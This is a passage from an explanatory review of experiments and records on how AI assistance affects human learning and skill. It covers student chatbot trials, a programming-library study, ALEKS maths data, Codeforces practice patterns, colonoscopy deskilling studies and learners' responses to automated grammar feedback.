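*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

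During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot, built on GPT-4, that usually gave a solution when asked. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints instead of answers and teachers' notes on the solution and common mistakes. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind this table.

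| Help during practice | Practice marks (out of 100) | Exam marks, no help (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In relative terms, practice marks were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. The chatbot group's exam marks were 17% lower, or about five marks out of 100, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The tutor group had no detectable loss on the exam, but its results are compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

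A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have placed the chatbot students well ahead of those with books, although they did worse on the exam. Both AI versions also narrowed the spread of practice marks, as expected from the arithmetic of assisted scores, but had no detectable effect on the spread of exam marks. Asking the students would not have revealed the teacher's error, because those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

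Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the chatbot harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, although it gave the right answer only about half the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' marks on the practice problem but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much, although students should have found the slips easier to spot. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?", and both results suggest that they were copying answers without working through them.

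Unlike the chatbot, the tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so comparing the two can't show how much each change helped.

### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse after using an AI that is always right. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through a series of fraction problems, and some could use GPT-5 with the solution already loaded. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same design with SAT-style reading questions.

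| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The filter removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they filtered people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

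A skipped problem counted as wrong, so some of the gap reflects people giving up rather than being unable to solve the problem. Judging from the averages, people in the second experiment solved about 79% of the problems they attempted after losing the AI, compared with 83% for those who never had it. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything. A job applicant would have more reason to persist, so the experiments may measure willingness to work without help more than the ability to do so. The group without AI also had a small advantage on the fractions test, because one of its three problems had appeared in the practice set, where they had worked on it by hand.

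After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the test problems, the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. The people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, because they scored 12 percentage points higher than the group that never had it, which practised in much the same way and solved 77%. The pretest had shown no significant differences, but it consisted of three easy problems. Similar selection could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, so that gap alone does not show that asking for answers harms learning.

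### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They gave 52 experienced Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the tasks.

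Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did this work, reported average quiz scores of 50% for programmers who had used AI and 67% for those who had not. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

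The two groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Supervising an AI's code requires debugging skill, so people who learn with an AI may become less able to catch its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

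| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
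| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve programmers in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of the group without AI. They are the higher-scoring half of their group, though, and the higher-scoring half of the group without AI presumably also beat 67%, so the similar averages don't show that these programmers lost nothing by using AI. Programmers who ask about concepts may also be more curious or more capable. The rows cover very few people, and the 86% comes from only two.

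In the first trial run, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings to make sure people worked without AI. Otherwise, many people in the comparison group would have used AI, and the quiz would not have measured their unaided ability.

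### Buying hints for logic puzzles

In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI, 43 could buy hints for 0.1 of a point each, and 39 could buy them for 0.18. Each hint revealed the correct place of one object.

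The 75 people who never took a hint, whether by choice or because they couldn't, improved from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last. The 49 who took hints reached 3.42 in the last phase. Most of the hint-takers also improved, so someone who looked only at their first and last scores could have concluded that practising with hints worked well.

The prediction errors mentioned earlier, 0.22 objects per minute too high for hint-takers and 0.15 too low for everyone else, are one finding. The researchers fitted a single line relating everyone's middle-phase and last-phase performance. The errors around such a line must cancel out, so if its predictions are too high for one group, they must be too low for the other. Among people who had scored equally well in the middle phase, those who had taken hints did about 0.37 objects per minute worse when working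 alone, roughly a tenth of the average.

Those who chose to take hints may have been slower learners to begin with. Only the price of hints was random, and the evidence for its effects is weak. People without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66 and those with cheap hints by 1.32. This order would be expected if easy help reduces learning. But the difference between the groups with no AI and cheap hints is statistically significant only if the test assumes in advance which group will do worse and accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm. On an ordinary two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. People took an average of 6.67 hints when they were cheap and 3.33 when they were expensive, but the evidence that price caused this difference is hardly stronger.

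In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy cheap hints were slower. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI and 87 for those who had been able to buy expensive hints. This was one of several comparisons, but it suggests that any harm from cheap hints was to speed rather than accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a model in which each person has a latent ability, meaning one that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from performance. Higher ability makes a person more accurate and faster, with some random variation in both. The model then links the first and last phases:

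final ability = initial ability + change

change = average gain + effect of initial ability + effect of solo share + individual variation

Solo share is the proportion of puzzle time that a person spent working before asking for any help. People with a higher solo share gained more ability. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20 available, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The number of hints a person took was not associated with the gain in ability once the model accounted for initial ability. Whether people first try the puzzle themselves may therefore matter more than how often they ask for help.

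The estimate for solo share is 0.125 on the model's scale, barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. When the researchers added the price of hints to the model, this interval widened to include zero, and the intervals for the two prices also included zero. The solo-share model predicted the results of people left out of the fitting only slightly better than a model that used the number of hints. The model allows for noisy measurement of ability, but it can't show whether working alone made people better or whether better learners preferred to work alone.

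### An experiment in which AI access helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students did better on later tests if they had been allowed to use AI. In proctored sessions, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the rooms allowed AI during the learning period, and about 70% of the students in those rooms used it. Everyone then took a short test, and a week later took a longer test and wrote a second essay, all without help.

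| Assessment without AI | Students who had not had AI | Gain from AI access | Gain in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test one week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. The gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to what structured human tutoring programmes achieve.

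Both results are open to doubt. Students in the AI rooms broke the rules of the first test more often, for instance by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the first gain, and when they dropped students who admitted to breaking the rules, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules at the second session, but the evidence for a gain there is weaker. If AI access had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The second essay showed a similarly uncertain gain of 0.24 standard deviations.

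Other experiments have had similar results. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 others in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these used purpose-built tutors or restricted chatbots, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it is evidence against any general claim that people learn less with AI.

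The chat logs show why the essays written with AI were a poor guide to ability. About six students had the chatbot do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but rated their second essays, written without the chatbot, slightly below. Students who used the chatbot mainly for explanations had almost no advantage on the first essay but appear to have kept most of their advantage on the tests. An assessor who relied on the first essays would have favoured the students who had learned least, although this is only an illustration because one group had only about six students.

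### Who does the thinking

The results seem less contradictory if a tool's effect depends on which part of the work it takes over. Many of the Turkish students let the chatbot solve the kind of problem that would appear on their exam, so they missed the practice they needed. Most of the Middlebury students who used AI had it explain the topic they were tested on. On average, students in the AI rooms spent about five percentage points less of their time on writing and about four points more on reading and searching. They may have learned more partly because the AI did some of the writing, which the knowledge tests did not measure.

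*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the thinking people do. One student may read hints passively until they give the answer away, while another may ask for a full solution and check every line. Researchers can randomly assign hints or answers, but none of the experiments Fan reviews randomly assigned the thinking itself. Fan therefore treats the idea that results depend on who does the thinking as a strong but unproven hypothesis.

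The best evidence for it comes from experiments that steer people towards a particular way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not raise their exam scores.

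But leaving more of the work to learners does not always help. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those who were only prompted to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than those told what to fix. A novice who doesn't know the rule about "I" and "me" may gain little from a checker that only prompts her to recheck her pronouns.

Time limits and incentives also differed between the experiments. Middlebury students had a fixed period and could win money for good test scores, so they had reason to spend any time they saved on learning. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. In ordinary coursework, a student who finishes early with a chatbot's help may just stop, and Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not cover that case.

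The AI's mistakes cannot fully explain why people did worse after losing it. The chatbot in the Turkish study was wrong half the time, but the AI in Liu and colleagues' study had the correct solutions, and people still did worse after it was taken away.

### Skill never formed, skill lost and disruption

People who have used a tool may do worse without it for at least three reasons. They may never have learned the skill because the tool did the work. They may have lost the skill through lack of practice. Or they may still have it but need time to adjust, as a driver who always uses satellite navigation might hesitate on the first few trips without it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who stops practising and gets worse, and "never-skilling" for a novice who never becomes good.

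Shen and Tamkin's experiment concerns a failure to gain skill rather than a loss of it, since no participant had used Trio before. The same is mostly true of the Turkish experiment, although teachers had already covered the topics and some students may have missed a chance to strengthen what they already knew. In the logic puzzles, people who took hints also seem to have improved less than others, rather than lost skill. So did the students in the life-support simulation whose aid carried out repairs for them.

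The fractions experiments are harder to interpret. In the second, people who had asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while the group without AI scored about the same on both. Adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the people who asked for answers had probably missed a warm-up that the others got, or resented having to work again after the AI had made the task effortless.

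In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to account for disruption by taking something away from the comparison group too. These participants had a panel of worked examples or reading tips beside the problems, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. This rules out the changed screen as an explanation, but not disappointment, because losing a panel of tips is much less disappointing than losing a helper that will answer every question. The final phase had only three problems, so the experiments also can't show whether people would soon have recovered.

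| What researchers do | What they can detect |
| --- | --- |
| Teach beginners with or without the tool, then test everyone at once | Weaker learning, possibly mixed with disruption |
| Test the same people again after a week or more | Weaker learning that lasts |
| Give several unaided tests in a row | Disruption, if the gap closes within minutes |
| Test skilled people before and after long use, alongside similar people who kept working without the tool | Skill lost |

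A delayed test also has drawbacks, because people may relearn the skill or go back to using the tool in the meantime, but it can still be informative. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. The shock of losing a chatbot is unlikely to last that long, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

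None of these experiments could have detected the loss of a well-established skill, because such a skill takes longer than a session or a term to fade. To study that loss, researchers have had to use records of people at work, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI support, and these records seldom involve random assignment.

An employer who wants to know how well an applicant writes today doesn't need to know which of the three explanations applies, as long as the applicant has had time to get used to writing without the checker. The explanation matters more to someone deciding how to respond to a low score. A person who is out of practice may need a few hours' refresher, while one who never learned the skill needs to be taught it. Both get the same mark on a single unaided test, and only a record of what they could do before they had the tool would tell them apart.

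## Records from colleges, programming contests and clinics

Many organisations have records of what people could do before they had AI tools. Colleges keep placement tests, programming websites store the code that users submit, and clinics log what doctors find. These records can cover far more people and longer periods than an experiment, and the people in them usually had real reasons to do well. But researchers didn't randomly assign the tools, and the records often don't show who used them. Researchers therefore compare results that AI should affect with results it shouldn't, such as scores on tests taken at home and scores on tests taken in a supervised room.

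### Maths problems that a chatbot can read

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problem using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. Word problems consist only of text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and adjust it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

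If students were using chatbots, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to their time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Times on both kinds of problem should have changed if students had become faster or ALEKS had changed.

One of the researchers sorted 100 problems by hand. A language model matched the researcher's sorting on 86 of them and then sorted the rest. Some problems are probably in the wrong group, but such mistakes would tend to shrink a difference between the groups rather than create one.

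The table gives the estimated change in study time by the third quarter of 2025, based on 3.2 million attempts at problems.

| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems hardly changed at any age. The fall in time on word problems was largest among older students, who do more of their work unsupervised. Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so an existing trend does not explain the fall.

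The size of the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. Rismanchian and colleagues assumed that the gap grew at a steady rate and estimated that it reached 26.9% after eleven quarters. The estimated fall is 10% in a model with a single drop at ChatGPT's release and 42% in one that lets the trend curve.

Students who spend less time on a problem may still learn as much if a chatbot's explanation saves them an hour of confusion. To check this, the researchers needed tests students had taken without a chatbot.

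### The same test at home and under supervision

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course a new student can enter. Some students take it in a proctored session at a testing centre, and others take it unsupervised. After ChatGPT's release, students in unproctored sessions answered word problems 11.6% faster relative to graph problems, while students in proctored sessions showed no change. If students had become quicker at word problems themselves, those in proctored sessions should have sped up too.

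Rismanchian and colleagues then checked whether the answers were correct. Students typically take the placement test once, practise on the platform and take it again. The software chooses most questions to suit each student's estimated level, which could distort a trend, so the researchers used only the one in thirty that it assigns at random, which they call retention questions.

| | Proctored | Unproctored |
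| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers analysed | 6,698 | 3,223 |
| Change in the odds of a right answer on word problems, relative to graph problems | −25% | +85% |

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If 60% of students would otherwise have solved a word problem, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 53%, and an 85% rise would raise it to about 74%. A college that looked only at its unproctored results would have thought its students were getting better at word problems, even though the proctored results were getting worse.

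Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the proctored odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, a fall in the odds of 2% to 44%. The reported significance level implies that the unproctored change could be anything from a 10% rise to a tripling. The proctored sample is spread over 66 questions and 22 quarters, which leaves fewer than five answers per question per quarter. A model with a single drop at ChatGPT's release fits the proctored answers almost as well as one with a steady decline, and its estimated fall of 18% is not statistically significant.

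Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite results rule out other explanations, since a new curriculum or weaker incoming students would not both lower proctored scores and raise unproctored ones. The opposite results are good evidence that students use AI during unproctored tests. They are weaker evidence that using AI while studying caused the fall in proctored scores, because the two changes could have separate causes. For example, if students who entered college after the pandemic read less well than earlier ones, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs in a testing centre, but could still do better at home by asking a chatbot.

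The retention records begin in mid-2020, so they cover little more than two years before ChatGPT in which such a trend might have appeared. The study times and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether the students who hurried through their practice were the ones who later did badly. They also never observed anyone using AI. Their explanation is more plausible because the randomised high-school trial in Turkey found the same kind of loss.

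Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The findings are unfavorable to the platform, since they suggest that it credits some students with knowledge they lack. But outsiders must request the data from the researchers to check the analysis.

The comparison may also stop working. AI systems can increasingly read images and operate a web browser, so students will be able to give them graph problems as well.

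### Programmers who practise in the open

Competitive programmers solve puzzles by writing short programs, which a website checks automatically. Anyone can practise with AI on Codeforces, the main site of this kind. The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university students, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students, hold supervised finals where contestants have no access to AI. The qualifying rounds generally restrict outside help too.

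Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and identified those who had reached either contest's finals. Yao could not see who used AI and looked instead for a pattern in their practice:

- solving more problems on the first attempt
- making fewer attempts per solved problem
- retrying less often within half an hour of a failure

AI-written code often works on the first submission, but when it fails, it is hard for the user to fix quickly. A record of first-try passes and slow fixes might therefore come from someone submitting AI-written code, but a programmer who tests her code carefully before submitting it would leave much the same record without using AI.

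Yao's own checks give further reasons for doubt. Users' habits were already changing before ChatGPT and did not jump when it came out. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, had much the same habits as later arrivals at the same stage of their careers. The newest users and those who had joined before 2019 did not differ on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most, but differed most on fairly hard ones. Skill alone does not explain the pattern either, since higher-rated users showed it slightly less before AI arrived. The pattern may be a poor proxy for AI use.

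Codeforces rates its users like chess players, by their results against one another in contests. Yao compared each user's average rating before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for the earlier rating. Among 5,283 users who had never reached the finals, a pattern one standard deviation more AI-like was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Among 1,407 finalists, the same difference was associated with a gain about 4 points smaller, with a plausible range from 16 points smaller to 9 points larger.

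Yao calls the contrast between the two groups suggestive, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The contrast was close to zero among people who had joined before 2019 and largest among those who joined after Copilot's release, as one would expect if AI were responsible. However, Yao excluded people who practised too little after ChatGPT's release, and finalists were more likely than others to be excluded. When Yao relaxed that requirement as far as possible, a more AI-like pattern was associated with reliably smaller gains among finalists too.

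Codeforces contests are unproctored, so the ratings do not cleanly measure unaided ability. The site has banned AI in rated contests since September 2024 but cannot enforce the ban. Yao therefore also examined scores at the supervised university finals. Among finalists who started competing after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems. This result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055) and is based on only 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates.

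Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better, and that only the second group gets through qualifying rounds without AI. This agrees with the experiments in which results seemed to depend on whether people did the thinking themselves. But finalists also differ from other users in talent, coaching and ambition, any of which could let them do well however they practise. Either way, an employer could not judge an applicant's ability from this pattern of AI use, because it went with slower progress in one group and possibly with better results in another.

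An outage can serve as an accidental withdrawal test, showing how people work without a tool they normally use. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a call centre whose AI assistant had outages. During the outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of that improvement may have come from ordinary experience, but the workers evidently had not become helpless without the assistant.

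### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Clinics provide a more direct comparison because they know when the AI was on. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

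Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. The 6% decline mentioned at the start comes from this study and is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared the three months or so before the AI arrived with the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

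| Period | AI | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the unaided rate is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A clinic that compared only the last two rows would have credited the AI with a gain of three points, even though both rates were lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefits in the same way if doctors treating the comparison group also use AI with other patients.

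A less worrying explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower both later rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later unaided group was slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. It also had a higher proportion of men, which should have raised the rate. Unaided detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But they lacked the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of inspection times, so they could not tell whether doctors hurried as the number of procedures rose.

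The decline was uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell further at centres that started with high ones. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which could explain why the best performers declined most. This could explain the overall fall only if the whole group had started with an unusually good three months.

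Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per procedure after AI was introduced as before. This suggests they did not miss more of them, but the growths were too rare for a firm conclusion.

If the AI did cause the fall, these doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark something. They had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and the AI had been in use for only a few months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was running. Sánchez describes a similar effect in mammography. Ten readers looked at scans with cancers that an AI had missed, and typically caught 71% of those cancers when working alone but 39% with the AI's prompts.

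Another possibility is that doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this skill reallocation in a 2025 letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining, which would be sensible with the AI on but harmful with it off. The Polish records cannot confirm this. In a reply published with the letter, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

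### Taking the AI away for good

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a comparison they planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

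| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was reliably better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The odds ratio was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced doctors and 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced doctors. Both intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69, but these figures account only for differences between doctors, not between patients. The experienced doctors' patients were about the same age in both phases, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for these doctors, though a smaller one remains possible. The median age of the less experienced doctors' patients rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the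 last. Older patients have more polyps, which could hide some decline in these doctors' ability to find them.

The trial may have been poorly suited to detecting a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests they relied on it little. The less experienced doctors had an average of seventeen months between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a decline. Three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

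The Norwegian outcome measure also differs from the Polish one. It excludes the smallest growths, and doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye. In the randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the extra growths found with AI were mostly small adenomas, so if a doctor grew careless about small growths, the Norwegian figures might not show it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out another difference that could reconcile the two results. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. A habit of waiting for the AI's markers could persist while a doctor regularly works with AI and fade after the doctor stops. Neither study followed the same doctors through both situations.

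### Learning with AI from the start

The worry about trainees is that they may never acquire the skill in the first place. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors from a single Polish centre, three trained with AI and three without. All had completed at least 500 supervised procedures. The study retrospectively examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all performed without AI.

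The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also had a higher detection rate for sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though the records lacked inspection times for 38% of patients.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the AI worked like a mentor. Trainees had to check every alert, including the many false ones, and may have learned to look more carefully by doing so. This kind of AI is closer to a hint than to a finished answer, because it marks a spot on the screen and the doctor has to judge what is there.

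The difference in adenoma detection is between two groups of only three doctors each, so its interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, which treats the 6,000 patients as the sample, understates the uncertainty. Earlier research found that trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates typically vary by about five points around the average, two groups of three will often differ by four points or more even if AI has no effect. The trainees were also not assigned at random, their mentors varied, and the researchers had no record of how well the trainees had performed during training.

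A larger Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also suggests no loss of skill. Over three years, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after its introduction, and doctors who already had high rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

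### What the clinics have not settled

The three studies with detailed results differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Orzeszko and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19, very experienced | 13, mixed experience | 6, newly trained |
| Measured without AI | Between days with AI | After AI was removed | After training ended |
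| Compared with | Same doctors, before AI | Same doctors, before AI | Other doctors, trained without AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided performance | Worse | No clear change | Better |
| Main rival explanation | Different patients and a heavier workload | Extra practice or older patients hid a loss | The doctors differed to begin with |

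These results concern different people at different moments, so it would be a mistake to average them or count how many point each way. Experienced doctors could become less attentive between sessions with AI, recover once it is gone, and train juniors who learn well from its alerts. All three effects could be real, or none of them, since each result has a plausible explanation that does not involve AI. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as an early signal rather than an established effect, which seems right.

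Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could follow the same doctors between sessions with AI and for several months after its removal, measuring the same outcome throughout and timing every inspection. Including a second group of doctors who never had AI would let researchers measure how much detection changes anyway as patients and workloads change, which they now have to guess.

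Clinics could use their own records to learn sooner how well doctors perform without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. But patients examined on those days would miss whatever benefit the AI provides. Randomised trials suggest that this benefit is substantial, while many studies of routine care have found none. A hospital that believes the trials would need a good reason to switch the AI off just to measure its doctors' unaided performance.

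## Evidence on whether people understand what they accept

A clinic's records show whether a doctor found a growth, and a finished letter shows whether its writer fixed a mistake, but neither shows how much the person understood. An applicant who accepts her grammar checker's correction to "between you and me" may learn the rule or soon forget the change. Researchers have studied understanding by asking people to explain their choices, testing them on new material, recording them as they work and asking how much they think they know. Much of this research concerns people writing in a second language, who regularly receive automated corrections.

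### How language learners respond to wrong corrections

Grammarly and Criterion are two of the tools that researchers have studied most. Grammarly usually suggests a replacement for the text it flags, while Criterion, from the Educational Testing Service, usually marks an error without correcting it. Both are wrong fairly often. In *Errors in Errors*, two native English speakers checked 1,136 of Grammarly's flags and judged about 79% of them accurate.

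Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It*, followed 32 students at an American university, most of them Chinese speakers, who revised four essays with Criterion. In a 70-minute training session beforehand, the researchers warned the students that Criterion makes mistakes and showed them examples of false alarms.

| What Criterion flagged | Share of all flags | How often students changed the text in response |
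| --- | --- | --- |
| A real error, correctly labelled | 75% | 73% |
| A real error, wrongly labelled | 14% | 72% |
| Text that was already correct | 11% | 56% |

The students were somewhat better than chance at telling false alarms from real errors, but they still changed correct text in response to more than half of the false alarms. The researchers did not judge whether each change was an improvement, so some may have been harmless. It was also reasonable to take the flags seriously, since 89% of them pointed to a real error.

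In *Exploring Automated Corrective Feedback in EFL Writing Classroom Context* (Hoang, 2021), students successfully corrected 56.2% of the errors that Criterion, an automated feedback tool, pointed out. Hoang also reports that they kept their original text in response to false alarms at a rate of 7.1%. If this is a share of the false alarms, the students changed correct text in response to more than nine in ten of them. But the figure could also be a share of all flags, in which case the students may have rejected many of the false alarms.

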